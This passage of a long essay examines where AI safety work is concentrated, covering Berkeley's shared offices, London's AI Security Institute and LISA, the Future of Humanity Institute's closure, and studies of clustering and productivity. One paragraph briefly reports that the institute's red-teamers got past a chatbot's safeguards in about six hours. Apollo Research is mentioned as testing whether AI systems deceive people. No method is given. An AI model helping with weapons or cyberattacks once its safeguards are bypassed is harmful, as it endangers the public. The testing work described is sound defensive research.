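The staff figures also contain errors. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 15 people at FAR.AI, while FAR.AI's own *Co-working Space Manager* advert mentions more than 30. Using 30 would raise the lower figure from 28% to 34%, although some of FAR.AI's staff work elsewhere. The sample also omits older or larger employers in both regions, such as MIRI and Redwood Research in Berkeley and the British government's AI Security Institute in London. It shows how the counting works but is only a rough guide to the whole field.

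### Graduates of training programmes

Following people from a training programme into their jobs would avoid having to guess their locations from an employer's address. MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, surveyed its alumni in early to mid 2024. Replies came from 72 people, 46% of the participants in its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023.

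With that response rate, the share of all alumni working in the Bay Area is very uncertain. If 60% of those who replied were working there, the share among all of the roughly 157 alumni could be anywhere from 27% to 82%, depending on where the others were. The survey is also too old to show where graduates work in 2026, and its participants all finished before much of the recent growth in AI safety jobs.

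### Safety teams inside the AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. Google DeepMind is based in London but also employs researchers in the Bay Area. Counting these companies' safety teams therefore raises the Bay Area's share of AI safety work, by an amount that depends on the teams' sizes and where their members work.

Nobody outside the AI companies can easily count their safety staff, because work that makes a model more reliable may or may not be safety work. Parmy Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner holds about 300 passengers. That many safety staff would make up about a fifth of the combined workforce if they are in addition to the 1,100 people on the list of organisations, or a little over a quarter of the 1,100 if the list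 already includes them.

A broader definition of AI safety work would count more people at the AI companies. According to 80,000 Hours, several thousand people work on major risks from AI, including researchers at the companies and in universities.

The table below uses the estimate of 28% to 43% for specialist organisations. For the companies, it uses a guess that 60% to 80% of safety staff are in the Bay Area, based on where the companies have their headquarters.

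| Companies' share of the workforce | Bay Area's share of the workforce |
|---|---|
| None | 28% to 43% |
| One fifth | 34% to 50% |
| Half | 44% to 62% |

Including university researchers who study AI safety outside specialist organisations would bring the Bay Area's share back down, because universities are spread around the world. A figure above half would then be hard to defend. If both companies and universities are excluded, London has almost as many staff as Berkeley, at least among the younger organisations in the sample.

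### The shared offices in Berkeley

Much of the independent work in Berkeley happens in a few shared buildings, where people from different employers can easily meet. The busiest is probably Constellation, a research centre near the downtown train station. Its *Research Program Coordinator* advert says more than 200 people from dozens of organisations work there each week, and hundreds of other researchers come for shorter visits each year. An earlier advert, *Programs Team Manager*, gave the weekly figure as more than 100.

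Constellation began as a project of Redwood Research. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million for its office. Professionals from about 20 organisations were then using the office, including some Open Philanthropy staff. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation General Support* added $3.2 million. Open Philanthropy was thus paying for a building where its employees worked alongside people who might apply to it for money. That probably helped Open Philanthropy to know its applicants, and it also gave people in Berkeley an advantage over applicants the funder never met.

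According to *General Hosting & Visitors*, Constellation gives regular access mainly to established people and organisations in its network whose work fits its mission and benefits from being close to the others. Newer researchers can get in through a fellowship. Constellation supports its own Astra Fellowship as well as fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI. It also runs briefings for senior decision-makers from outside the field and offers office space and advice to new organisations.

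FAR.AI's co-working space, FAR.Labs, is smaller. It opened in downtown Berkeley in March 2023, and later that year it reported about 30 members and hoped to reach 40 to 50. FAR.AI gave the number as over 40 in an advert for a manager of the space. According to FAR.AI's *Programs* page, visitors can use the space free for up to four weeks, and longer memberships are priced to cover running costs.

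Grants have also paid for some of the office's costs. Good Ventures lists $280,000 from Open Philanthropy for the office and, in a later entry, $1.7 million over three years. With 40 members, the larger grant comes to about $14,000 per member a year. Unless most of that money went on free visits and events, the members were not paying the full cost of their desks. In July 2026, FAR.AI announced its first international office, in Singapore, which will be its centre for Asia (*FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*, 2026).

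Few people have a permanent desk at Lighthaven, which mainly hosts conferences and residential programmes. When its seven buildings opened for bookings in 2023, Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* quoted roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, with lower prices for projects Lightcone considered good for the world. Lightcone has since reported more than 35 programmes and large events in a year, with many thousands of attendees. That total presumably counts people once for each event they attend.

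Clients who rent Lighthaven pay for most of its costs. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's December 2025 fundraising appeal, the campus cost about $3.6 million that year and earned about $3.2 million, and donations covered the difference. The costs included $1 million in mortgage interest, so without the mortgage the campus would have had a surplus of about $600,000. Outside organisations ran almost all the events. Lightcone ran two, a conference for bloggers that drew more than 600 people and a month-long residency at which 41 writers each published a post every day.

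Lightcone's finances are less secure than the bookings suggest. It also runs LessWrong, which earns little, and Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, no longer funds Lightcone. In its appeal, Lightcone warned that it expected to shut down and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million.

### Has the centre moved to San Francisco?

In January 2025, Manifund, a charity that channels donations to EA and AI safety projects, applied for funding to open a shared workspace in San Francisco. Manifund's *100-200 person coworking & events space in SF* (2025) praised Constellation, FAR.Labs and Lighthaven but argued that the most advanced AI development was happening across the bay, where OpenAI, Anthropic and many start-ups and investors had offices.

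The space opened that February as Mox and had more than 40 members about six weeks later. By early 2026 it had 183 members, with 50 to 80 people there on a typical working day, and had expanded to all four floors of its building. In its fundraising appeal for 2026, Mox said that San Francisco had no hub for AI safety until it arrived. Mox had an interest in saying so because it was asking for donations, but the claim is consistent with most of the independent groups having long been in Berkeley.

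Mox was spending about $130,000 a month and earning about $100,000 from memberships, private offices and visiting programmes. It had raised $550,000 from donors in 2025, well short of its lowest target, but met a $450,000 goal in March 2026. It expected to cover its running costs by the end of the year.

Mox is also San Francisco's main EA space and hosts start-ups, animal welfare groups and the city's ACX meetups, so many of its 183 members do not work on AI safety. Constellation is more specialised and probably busier. It has more than 200 people a week, while Mox's daily figure implies between about 80 and 200 if a typical visitor comes on two or three of the five weekdays.

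Berkeley's independent organisations do not seem to be leaving. Constellation's weekly numbers roughly doubled between its two adverts, and MIRI, METR and ARC were still advertising jobs in Berkeley. Some Berkeley groups, including MIRI, FAR.AI and Redwood Research, have joined a scheme that lets their staff drop in at Mox, but this looks more like a way to work in San Francisco for a day than a move there.

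OpenAI and Anthropic, which have their headquarters in San Francisco, have grown much faster than the non-profits. If their safety teams number in the hundreds, San Francisco may already employ more people in AI safety than Berkeley does. Many of those employees could still live in Berkeley and take the train to work, and some of the companies' newest researchers start in Berkeley on fellowships that Constellation supports. The EA Survey can't show which city has more AI safety workers because it treats the whole Bay Area as one place.

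### Are rationalists still a large part of the workforce?

Rationalists are probably a minority of AI safety workers, though a substantial one in the Bay Area. The best evidence is indirect. In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed people it thought were doing some of the most promising work on global catastrophic risks, including AI safety, and asked what had influenced their careers. About 350 replied, and each could choose up to four main influences. Lightcone's appeal reproduces the results, rounded to the nearest five:

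| Influence | People who chose it | Share of 350 |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | 36% |
| University groups | 90 | 26% |
| EA conferences | 70 | 20% |
| Open Philanthropy | 60 | 17% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 45 | 13% |
| LessWrong, apart from Yudkowsky | 40 | 11% |

Between 13% and 24% chose at least one of the last two options, depending on how many chose both. This supports Gaensbauer's impression in 2022 that most newcomers were arriving through effective altruism.

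People who chose LessWrong as an influence were not necessarily rationalists. Some readers don't attend meetups, and a rationalist might well have listed 80,000 Hours and a university group instead. Open Philanthropy also chose whom to invite, so the survey leans towards people Open Philanthropy's staff knew and admired. The survey included people outside the Bay Area and covered risks other than AI.

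Mingyuan's pre-pandemic figure of about 400 rationalists in the Bay Area allows a rough estimate of their share of AI safety jobs there. If a third of them worked on AI safety, which is a guess, that would be about 130 people. If 45% of the 1,100 people at the listed organisations, or about 500, work in the Bay Area, rationalists would fill roughly a quarter of those jobs. The share would be smaller if the companies' safety teams were included, unless those teams had hired rationalists at the same rate.

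Rationalists may have more influence than their numbers suggest. In its fundraising appeal, Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, claims that the site's ideas have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Lightcone had an incentive to emphasize its influence, and having read the essays years ago doesn't make an executive part of the community. Still, the claim matters because these leaders decide how many safety researchers their companies hire, and in which city.

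## How did London, Oxford and other cities become centres of AI safety work?

Outside the Bay Area, AI safety work mostly grew up around institutions that were in their cities for other reasons. London had an AI company and the British government, Oxford had a research institute, and Washington had Congress and the federal agencies. Local rationalist and effective altruist groups supplied some of the staff, but they rarely came before the institutions, with Prague the clearest exception.

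### London: DeepMind and the British government

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010. Peter Thiel, who was also supporting MIRI, was an early investor. Hassabis recalled that Thiel thought nobody could build a big technology company outside Silicon Valley, and that the founders had to persuade him otherwise. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and kept it in London.

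DeepMind's founders knew people who worried about existential risk almost from the start. Hassabis spoke at a conference on AI in Oxford in January 2011, according to Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a history of the institute that organised the conference. But DeepMind was a company trying to build AI, and there is no sign that it chose London because of the city's rationalists.

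The British government became a major employer in AI safety in 2023. That year Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of development surprised even them, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. In November he announced what is now the AI Security Institute. Altman and Amodei ran companies in San Francisco, so Bay Area executives helped create one of London's largest employers in AI safety.

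The institute specialises in testing AI systems. Its staff try to get them to help with weapons or cyberattacks, then tell the companies about any gaps in the safeguards. They have found major gaps in every leading model they have tested, and got through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But the institute has no power to regulate, and the companies do not tell its researchers how they trained the models.

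By its own account, the AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, though an older description on its website lists over 30. It also funds research elsewhere. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects in a £27 million programme on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. The equivalent American agency gets $10 million a year, according to Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight*. At the exchange rate The Star used, the British institute has almost nine times as much. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised the institute another £120 million, nearly two years of its current budget.

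Recruiting is harder than one would expect from the budget. Staff below the senior leadership can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some call the job a government "tour of duty", so they presumably expect to leave eventually. Ian Hogarth, the chair, sold his early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of perhaps $900 billion.

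The institute offers staff access to models before their release, powerful computers and a route to ministers instead of high pay. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister. Xander Davies, an American who leads its simulated attacks on AI systems, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Geoffrey Irving, who joined as a scientist after leading teams at AI companies, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he saw many cases of technical research shaping important policy decisions. He has an interest in believing this, but anyone who shares his belief has a good reason to accept lower pay to work in Westminster.

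### LISA and its training programmes

London's non-profit work has a different origin. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office near Old Street, opened in September 2023. Its early occupants included BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, and Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems will deceive people (Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*). Apollo had started in London that year.

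LISA's main contribution may be the training programmes it houses. Fox describes ARENA as a four-to-five-week course in the engineering skills that safety researchers need. LASR Labs is a 13-week, full-time, in-person programme in which participants do supervised research. MATS has used the office for an extension of its programme, and LISA also lists PIBBSS and Pivotal among the programmes it has housed. A newcomer could therefore learn the basics, try a research project and meet an employer in one building. Until then, this had been much easier in Berkeley.

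*LASR Labs Winter 2027 applications are open* reports that 90% of alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The organisers use this figure to attract applicants, and it doesn't show how many alumni stayed in London. But the first two employers they name are the AI Security Institute and Apollo, so at least some graduates found work nearby.

MATS and ARENA both say they relied on LISA's office. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Henry Sleight writes that one round of the MATS extension "would not have been possible without LISA", and that one participant took a job with another organisation in the building. Sleight and Callum McDougall, who wrote ARENA's testimonial, both sat on LISA's advisory board, so neither is independent. Sleight's claim is still plausible, because MATS had only one staff member in London at the time.

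Donors who also paid for much of the work in Berkeley supported LISA. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI London Coworking Space* records a grant of £640,000 over two years, and its *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a further £1,268,000. The AI Security Institute spends more than that total every fortnight. Without LISA, London would still have had DeepMind and the government, but people without an established career would have had fewer ways into AI safety work.

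### American companies arrive

In 2023, OpenAI chose London for its first office abroad. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced new offices there within days of each other, both near Google DeepMind's at King's Cross. According to Eastern Eye's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's push to make London their next big base*, each company then had around 200 people in the city. Anthropic took space for 800 and OpenAI for more than 500, so their combined staff could roughly triple.

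Skilled staff and government encouragement both helped attract AI companies to London. In NDTV's *US AI Giants Like Anthropic And OpenAI Are Opening Offices In London*, Mike Wiseman of the property company British Land named "talent" as the main reason companies come. British Land has an interest in promoting London, but years of hiring by DeepMind and the universities support his claim. British officials had also been courting Anthropic since its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and reportedly suggested a larger London office and a second stock market listing. When Anthropic expanded its London office, the technology secretary called it a vote of confidence in Britain, as City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* reported.

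Those offices can hold 1,300 people, most of whom will presumably work on products, sales or general research. If one in ten worked on safety, which is only a guess, that would be 130 people, more than the three London non-profits in the earlier sample employed combined.

Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, reports that the boom is also squeezing British start-ups. A safety non-profit that needs the same engineers and similar offices is likely to have similar trouble and, unlike a start-up, cannot offer employees shares.

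### The Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford had an institute working on existential risk before the rationalist community existed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the university in 2005, with money from James Martin, a technology entrepreneur. A small part of the more than £70 million Martin had given Oxford paid for a few researchers for three years. In November 2006 FHI helped to start Overcoming Bias, the blog that LessWrong later grew out of. Toby Ord, a researcher at FHI, helped to found effective altruism.

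AI was a minor subject at FHI at first. The institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and funding was so tight that they had to take on projects such as the ethics of human enhancement to pay the bills. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, in 2011 and 2012, and in 2017 it added a programme on AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage the technology.

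After the book came out, Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, according to Sandberg. The 2018 grant alone was larger than the total Open Philanthropy had given MIRI by mid-2022. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, plus students and visitors, in an office with desks wherever they would fit.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) could not spend much of the second grant because the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, had to approve its appointments. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money. The governance team, by then FHI's largest, left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "administrative headwinds".

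Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute believed the faculty was deliberately stifling it. They invented a unit of administrative effort, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into their account after the funder and the university had approved it. Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the university could not readily accept money to expand a forecasting project during the pandemic, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the project never expanded.

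The university had grievances too. FHI staff travelled without filling in risk assessments and used Gmail when they were supposed to use Outlook. They once bought a guest a SIM card and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty got the bill. These are small things, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, wrote that being uncooperative constantly did it serious harm. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 in a letter saying that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg also concedes that FHI invested too little in those relations.

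Another crisis came in January 2023, when Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, with an apology, because a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him and investigated, and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist. According to Bostrom, the university later said that the email had nothing to do with FHI's closure and that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

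Much of Ough's account comes from former FHI staff, because the faculty's chair declined to comment and the university only repeated a short statement. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in a more conventional academic way, was still running in the same faculty when FHI closed, which is the best evidence against a general hostility to such research. The university's rules probably made FHI's decline likely, and Bostrom's neglect of the faculty made it harder to avoid.

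FHI's hiring freeze began in the same year that mingyuan's *Location Discussion Takeaways* suggested Oxford as a fallback for the rationalist community, so people who moved there for FHI would have arrived just as it stopped hiring.

### Where FHI's people went

Ough's article and the list of affiliates that GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, keeps on its website help to trace where FHI's researchers went. Here are ten of the better known, including some who left long before it closed:

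| Researcher | Later employer | Employer's base |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Google DeepMind | London |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI, then the AI Security Institute | San Francisco, then London |
| Toby Ord | Oxford Martin School | Oxford |
| Stuart Armstrong | Aligned AI | Oxford |
| Eric Drexler | RAND Europe | Cambridge, England |
| Anders Sandberg | Mimir Center | Stockholm |
| Jan Kulveit | Charles University | Prague |
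| Baobao Zhang | Syracuse University | Syracuse, New York |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, then Anthropic | San Francisco |
| Owain Evans | Truthful AI | Berkeley |

Only two of the ten ended up with employers in the Bay Area, while a third went there and came back. Prominent researchers can find work in more places than most people, so this is weak evidence about the junior staff. The two who went, Leike and Evans, were still important losses. Leike helped develop the method of training language models on human judgements that every major AI company now uses, and Evans helped create a widely used test of whether models tell the truth.

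### Wytham Abbey

Oxford lost FHI and its main conference centre for effective altruists, Wytham Abbey, in the same month. The charity Effective Ventures had bought the Abbey, a manor house outside the city, in April 2022 to host conferences and other events. Open Philanthropy recommended £17.3 million for the purchase, renovation and running costs, and hoped the venue would strengthen the community of people working on global catastrophic risks.

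Two years later, after hearing from the main donors, the charity's board decided to sell. *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* says the project had money only until the end of April. Max Daniel, who led Open Philanthropy's evaluation, had recommended ending the funding and selling the house. Open Philanthropy thought the staff had run it well, but had since raised its standard for grants.

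The charity completed the sale in November 2025. The price was £5.95 million, according to the charity's accounts, as cited in Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). This was £11.35 million less than the grants, but some of the difference had paid for renovation and two years of events, so the loss on the building was smaller. The charity chose not to wait for the market in country houses to recover.

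Wytham depended on a few donors and had to close when they changed their minds, whereas Lighthaven in Berkeley gets most of its income from clients. Because Wytham was outside Oxford, it may also have had fewer organisations nearby to rent it.

Most of the AI safety work that remains in Oxford is research on governance. James Martin's gift created the Oxford Martin School, which provided 60% of FHI's funding until 2016. The school now has an AI Governance Initiative, where Ord works. In 2025 the initiative ran a workshop in Vancouver on technical methods for governing AI and accepted 64 of the 80 papers it received. It also organised sessions for governments and AI companies in Geneva.

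### Cambridge, Washington, Boston and Prague

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies a wide range of threats including AI, opened in 2012. Its founding director was Ó hÉigeartaigh, then FHI's administrator. A second institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, followed in 2016, with Oxford as a partner. The online course that became BlueDot Impact also started in Cambridge. When BlueDot joined LISA, some of Cambridge's work moved to London, an hour away by train.

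AI safety work in Washington focuses on policy. Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology there in 2019, with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, to advise policymakers on AI and other technologies. Helen Toner, one of the generation that left Melbourne, helped found it after working in the Bay Area. The government's own testing agency is small, but anyone who hopes to influence American law has to spend time near the people who write it, and would have to even if the city had no ACX meetups or effective altruists.

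Boston's strength is university research, especially at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Future of Life Institute also began in Boston. It organised two influential conferences on AI safety and gave FHI's researchers $1.8 million in its first round of grants. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an expansion in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Anthropic announces expansion in Cambridge after ex-employee critsizes AI companies* (Petersen, 2026) reports that some officials welcomed it, while other people worried about jobs and about AI agents breaking into computer systems. Boston also has one of the largest ACX groups, but the universities are enough to explain both the group and the employers.

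Czech rationalists and effective altruists were organising in Prague, and attending CFAR's workshops, before anyone there offered a career in AI safety. Kulveit, who came from that community, worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023 and set up a research group at Charles University that studies what happens when many AI systems and people interact. The group is small, but through it Kulveit brought some of what he had learned in Oxford back to Prague.

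Singapore may become a centre of AI safety work in the way London did. Its government has set up an institute similar to Britain's, as have Canada, Japan and several other countries, and FAR.AI has chosen the city for its first office abroad.

### What drew the work to each city

| City | First important institution | Main reasons for growth | Did a local group come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | DeepMind, 2010 | A company, then government; donors for the non-profits | It mattered mainly for the non-profits |
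| Oxford | FHI, 2005 | A university and its donors | No, FHI helped to start the movements |
| Cambridge, England | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2012 | A university | Only for the training courses |
| Washington | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2019 | Government and a donor | It made little difference |
| Boston area | Future of Life Institute, 2014 | Universities, now also a company | Probably, but universities explain both |
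| Prague | Kulveit's research group, 2022 | The local group; cheaper living | Yes |

Visa rules probably helped London's AI safety community grow, though they didn't start its growth. Since 2022, recent graduates of leading foreign universities have been able to live and work in Britain for two years without a job offer, which suits people who want to take a short course and then look for work. The United States has no equivalent, and an employer there may have to enter a lottery to get a visa for a new recruit. Before 2021, Britain's advantage was greater for citizens of other European countries, who could move there freely.

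Living costs explain very little of this growth. London, Oxford and Boston are all expensive. Blackpool was much cheaper, and the hotel there attracted people who needed a few quiet months, but no large employer followed them. Having an organisation that can pay salaries seems to matter more than low rent.

### Did these centres grow at the Bay Area's expense?

AI safety work in London, Oxford and other cities mostly grew alongside the work in Berkeley. The British government would not have spent £66 million a year in Berkeley, and Georgetown could not have moved its policy centre there. Constellation kept growing in Berkeley while LISA and the AI Security Institute were expanding in London. London's growth did not have to leave fewer researchers in California, because the number of people entering the field was rising and some of them were training in London.

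People move between the two regions in both directions. Leung came back from OpenAI, and 80,000 Hours returned to Britain in 2019, while Leike and Evans are now in California. Nobody seems to have published a count of moves in each direction, and the EA Surveys include too many people outside AI safety to be used as a substitute.

London's public and non-profit employers may now be at greater risk of losing researchers to nearby companies than to Berkeley. If the AI Security Institute lost ten researchers a year to the new company offices at King's Cross, the number of people working on AI safety in London would stay the same, but the government would have fewer people to test the companies' models.

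People entering the field still have much better options than they did when the Melbourne generation left for Berkeley. A Londoner with the same ambition can now train at Old Street, apply to the government, a non-profit or three of the largest AI companies, and keep going to the same local meetup.

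## What does gathering in one place do for AI safety work?

People can now work on AI safety in several cities, so the case for Berkeley depends on whether having much of the field nearby improves the work. In 2020 Scott Alexander argued that the Bay Area suited the work even if it made people less happy. He thought it helped with hiring programmers and also let people promoting effective altruism socialise with professors from Berkeley and Stanford. He added that occasional readers of LessWrong, who might become more involved, were more likely to live there than in any other city the community might choose. Austin was perhaps the only rival he could imagine.

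### Hiring and changing jobs

Berkeley's employers can recruit people who have already moved there for other reasons. In *Location Discussion Takeaways*, mingyuan noted that talented people keep arriving to study at the university or take technology jobs, and that some of them end up in the community and its organisations. An institute in a small town would have to persuade each recruit to move there just to work at the institute.

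Vaniver, a LessWrong member who had moved from Austin to work for MIRI, would have liked every organisation in the same place for getting work done, but a healthy community near every major university and technology centre for recruiting people. By his count, about two of the six people on LessWrong's core team were American, and the others were in the US on visas. So Berkeley could attract people from abroad, but he couldn't tell whether an institute in Oxford would have attracted more.

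Once people have arrived, they can change employers easily. Mingyuan and Oliver Habryka had each worked at four rationalist or EA organisations, though not the same four. Mingyuan thought this was possible only because so many members lived in the area. People who change jobs bring some knowledge of how their last employer worked. Vaniver suggested that without a single hub, people might still have changed jobs by moving between Boston, Seattle and the Bay Area. That would have spread their experience more widely, but they would have had to move house each time.

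The choice of jobs also gives people the lines of retreat that mingyuan valued, since they can leave an employer without losing their friends. Programmers get most of this benefit. One participant in the 2020 debate guessed that about half of LessWrong's members worked in software, and that the other half could earn about as much in cheaper places. Another, who didn't code and felt too old for university circles, said Berkeley seemed more "all-in" than most places. This person disliked the city's politics and felt able to speak freely only among rationalists, so they would have had almost no company if they left the community.

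### Chance meetings and the revival of LessWrong

Video calls are a poor substitute for the chance meetings that happen in a hub, because those can't be scheduled. Some of the best evidence on such meetings comes from Christian Catalini's study of a Paris university campus where asbestos removal forced laboratories to move. *Proximity Matters* (2024), a paper on collaboration in AI research, cites his finding that being in the same place made researchers 3.5 times as likely to publish together. Because the researchers had not chosen their new neighbours, this is much stronger evidence that proximity leads to collaboration than the fact that friends often work together. But the finding concerns people who share a building, so it supports offices like Constellation in Berkeley or LISA in London more directly than it supports putting both offices in one city.

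Mingyuan gave the revival of LessWrong as an example of a project that came out of friendships in Berkeley. She thought there were other such stories, but this was the only one she felt confident telling. By her account, Habryka considered it very unlikely that he would have started the new site if he hadn't known Vaniver socially. Habryka had moved to the Bay Area because MIRI and CFAR were there, and she believed Vaniver had too.

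Vaniver gave Berkeley less of the credit. He had laid the groundwork while living in Austin, and suspected that living there was a core reason he still cared about the website. If he had been surrounded by rationalists, he might have thought the website's decline was sad but gone to their events instead. He still needed to see people in person, so he flew to CFAR reunions and solstice gatherings.

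In October 2016 Vaniver moved to the Bay Area for a job at MIRI. As he remembered it, Habryka settled on the project at a New Year's party a couple of months later. Living in the same city made it easy for them to meet each other and the people whose support they needed. But Vaniver wasn't sure video calls would have been worse. They had arranged most of their meetings with Yudkowsky in advance, so chance encounters with him had mattered little.

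These accounts are compatible because Habryka was explaining his own decision and Vaniver was mostly describing what came before it. Austin seems to have kept Vaniver interested, and Berkeley probably gave him a partner and sped up the last steps. Berkeley had also contributed to the problem they were solving, since some writers had stopped posting once they could talk to their housemates instead.

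One success is weak evidence of how often a hub produces new projects. Nobody knows how many other projects never started because the likely founders lived in different cities, or because they moved to Berkeley and took jobs there.

### Being near the AI companies

Safety researchers who live near the AI companies can get to know the companies' staff, hear their concerns and perhaps influence them. For example, the company fellowships at Constellation let newcomers get to know a company's researchers before applying for a job. One participant in 2020 thought the community relied too much on a single hub, but still considered it a huge advantage to be close to the people shaping the future.

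The same participant said that visiting people is easy within Berkeley, but crossing the Bay Area can take as long as a flight between European cities. So working in Berkeley doesn't guarantee much contact with a company in San Francisco or the South Bay.

London now has some of this advantage too. The AI Security Institute gets early access to models without being in California, because companies have reasons to cooperate with a government. A small non-profit doesn't have that influence, so it probably gains more from knowing people at the companies. People who want to meet senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are still better off near San Francisco.

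### Do larger clusters make people more productive?

*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) is an attempt to measure how gathering affects inventors. Moretti compared the number of patents each inventor produced with the number of inventors in the same field and city, using patents filed by 109,846 inventors in the United States between 1971 and 2007. The ten largest clusters in computer science contained 69% of the country's inventors in that field.

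His main estimate was an elasticity of 0.0676, which means that inventors in a cluster 1% larger produce about 0.07% more patents each. If the number of inventors nearby doubles, each inventor's output is multiplied by:

2^0.0676 ≈ 1.048

That is an increase of 4.8%. The same formula gives a rough idea of what a second centre would cost AI safety work. Suppose all of the roughly 600 technical staff at specialist organisations worked in one city, and half of them then moved to another. Everyone would have half as many colleagues nearby:

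0.5^0.0676 ≈ 0.9542

600 × (1 − 0.9542) ≈ 27

The field would lose the equivalent of 27 people's work, but the second city would make up for that if it brought in about as many people who would not have joined otherwise. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, though some of them would presumably have worked on AI safety elsewhere. On these numbers, a second centre doesn't have to recruit many people to be worth having.

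By the same formula, someone who moves from a city with 50 colleagues to one with 500 would get about 17% more done. A researcher in a small group could therefore have a good reason to move to Berkeley, even if the field as a whole would lose little by having two centres.

These figures hold only if larger clusters cause inventors to produce more. Promising inventors who would have done just as well elsewhere might instead be moving to large clusters. Moretti tried to rule this out by following inventors who moved. In a comment with the same title as Moretti's paper, Michael Wiebe (2026) showed that the test did not use the changes in cluster size that came from moving. When he corrected it, he found no effect, though he allowed that errors in the data on who had moved could have hidden a real one.

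Moretti also wanted to rule out causes such as local subsidies, which could both attract inventors and raise their output. He used changes in the number of inventors in other cities to isolate the effect of cluster size. But he had not sorted the data by city, so his code sometimes subtracted one city's figure from another's. After Wiebe fixed this, the result was no longer statistically significant.

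The correlation survives these corrections, but it is weaker evidence for gathering than it first seemed. In an appendix, Wiebe estimated the elasticity at 0.0588, which implies a 4.2% gain from doubling a cluster's size. He also found that each doubling is associated with about 5% fewer citations per patent from later patents. Companies in big clusters may be filing more low-value patents to use in lawsuits.

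One of Wiebe's corrections strengthens the case for large clusters. *Moretti replication published in AER* reports a much higher elasticity in the largest clusters, which roughly triples Moretti's estimate of what the country would lose by spreading inventors evenly. Tripling the loss in the AI safety example brings it to about 80 people. However, Wiebe's estimate falls back to about Moretti's original figure when he adjusts for patent quality, and it still depends on the effect being causal.

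Coefficient Giving had hired Wiebe to extend Moretti's paper, which he says was the main evidence on technology clusters behind the funder's housing policy grants. He does not mention the funder's AI safety grants.

### What happens when a team works at a distance?

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers and 4 million patents. A paper counted as disruptive if later work tended to cite it without citing the earlier papers it built on. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores very high on this measure, while the 2001 human genome paper scores low.

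About 28% of papers by teams in one city were disruptive, compared with 22% of those by teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers controlled for field, period, team size and the scientists themselves, which left shares of 20.4% and 19.5%. For patents, the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to less than 2.

Distance seems to make a bigger difference to who does what. Lin and colleagues analyzed contribution statements from nearly 90,000 papers and found that the same scientists helped conceive the research 63% of the time in local teams and 51% of the time in remote ones. Some of this gap may arise because scientists who already have an idea sometimes look abroad for someone to run a particular experiment.

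The result for junior researchers is the most relevant to AI safety. In local teams, two authors were about equally likely to conceive the research together even when one was cited far more than the other. In remote teams, the chance fell from 33% for similarly cited authors to 23% for the most unequal pairs. Newcomers to AI safety often need to learn which questions are worth asking, and they may not learn this if a distant supervisor gives them only technical tasks.

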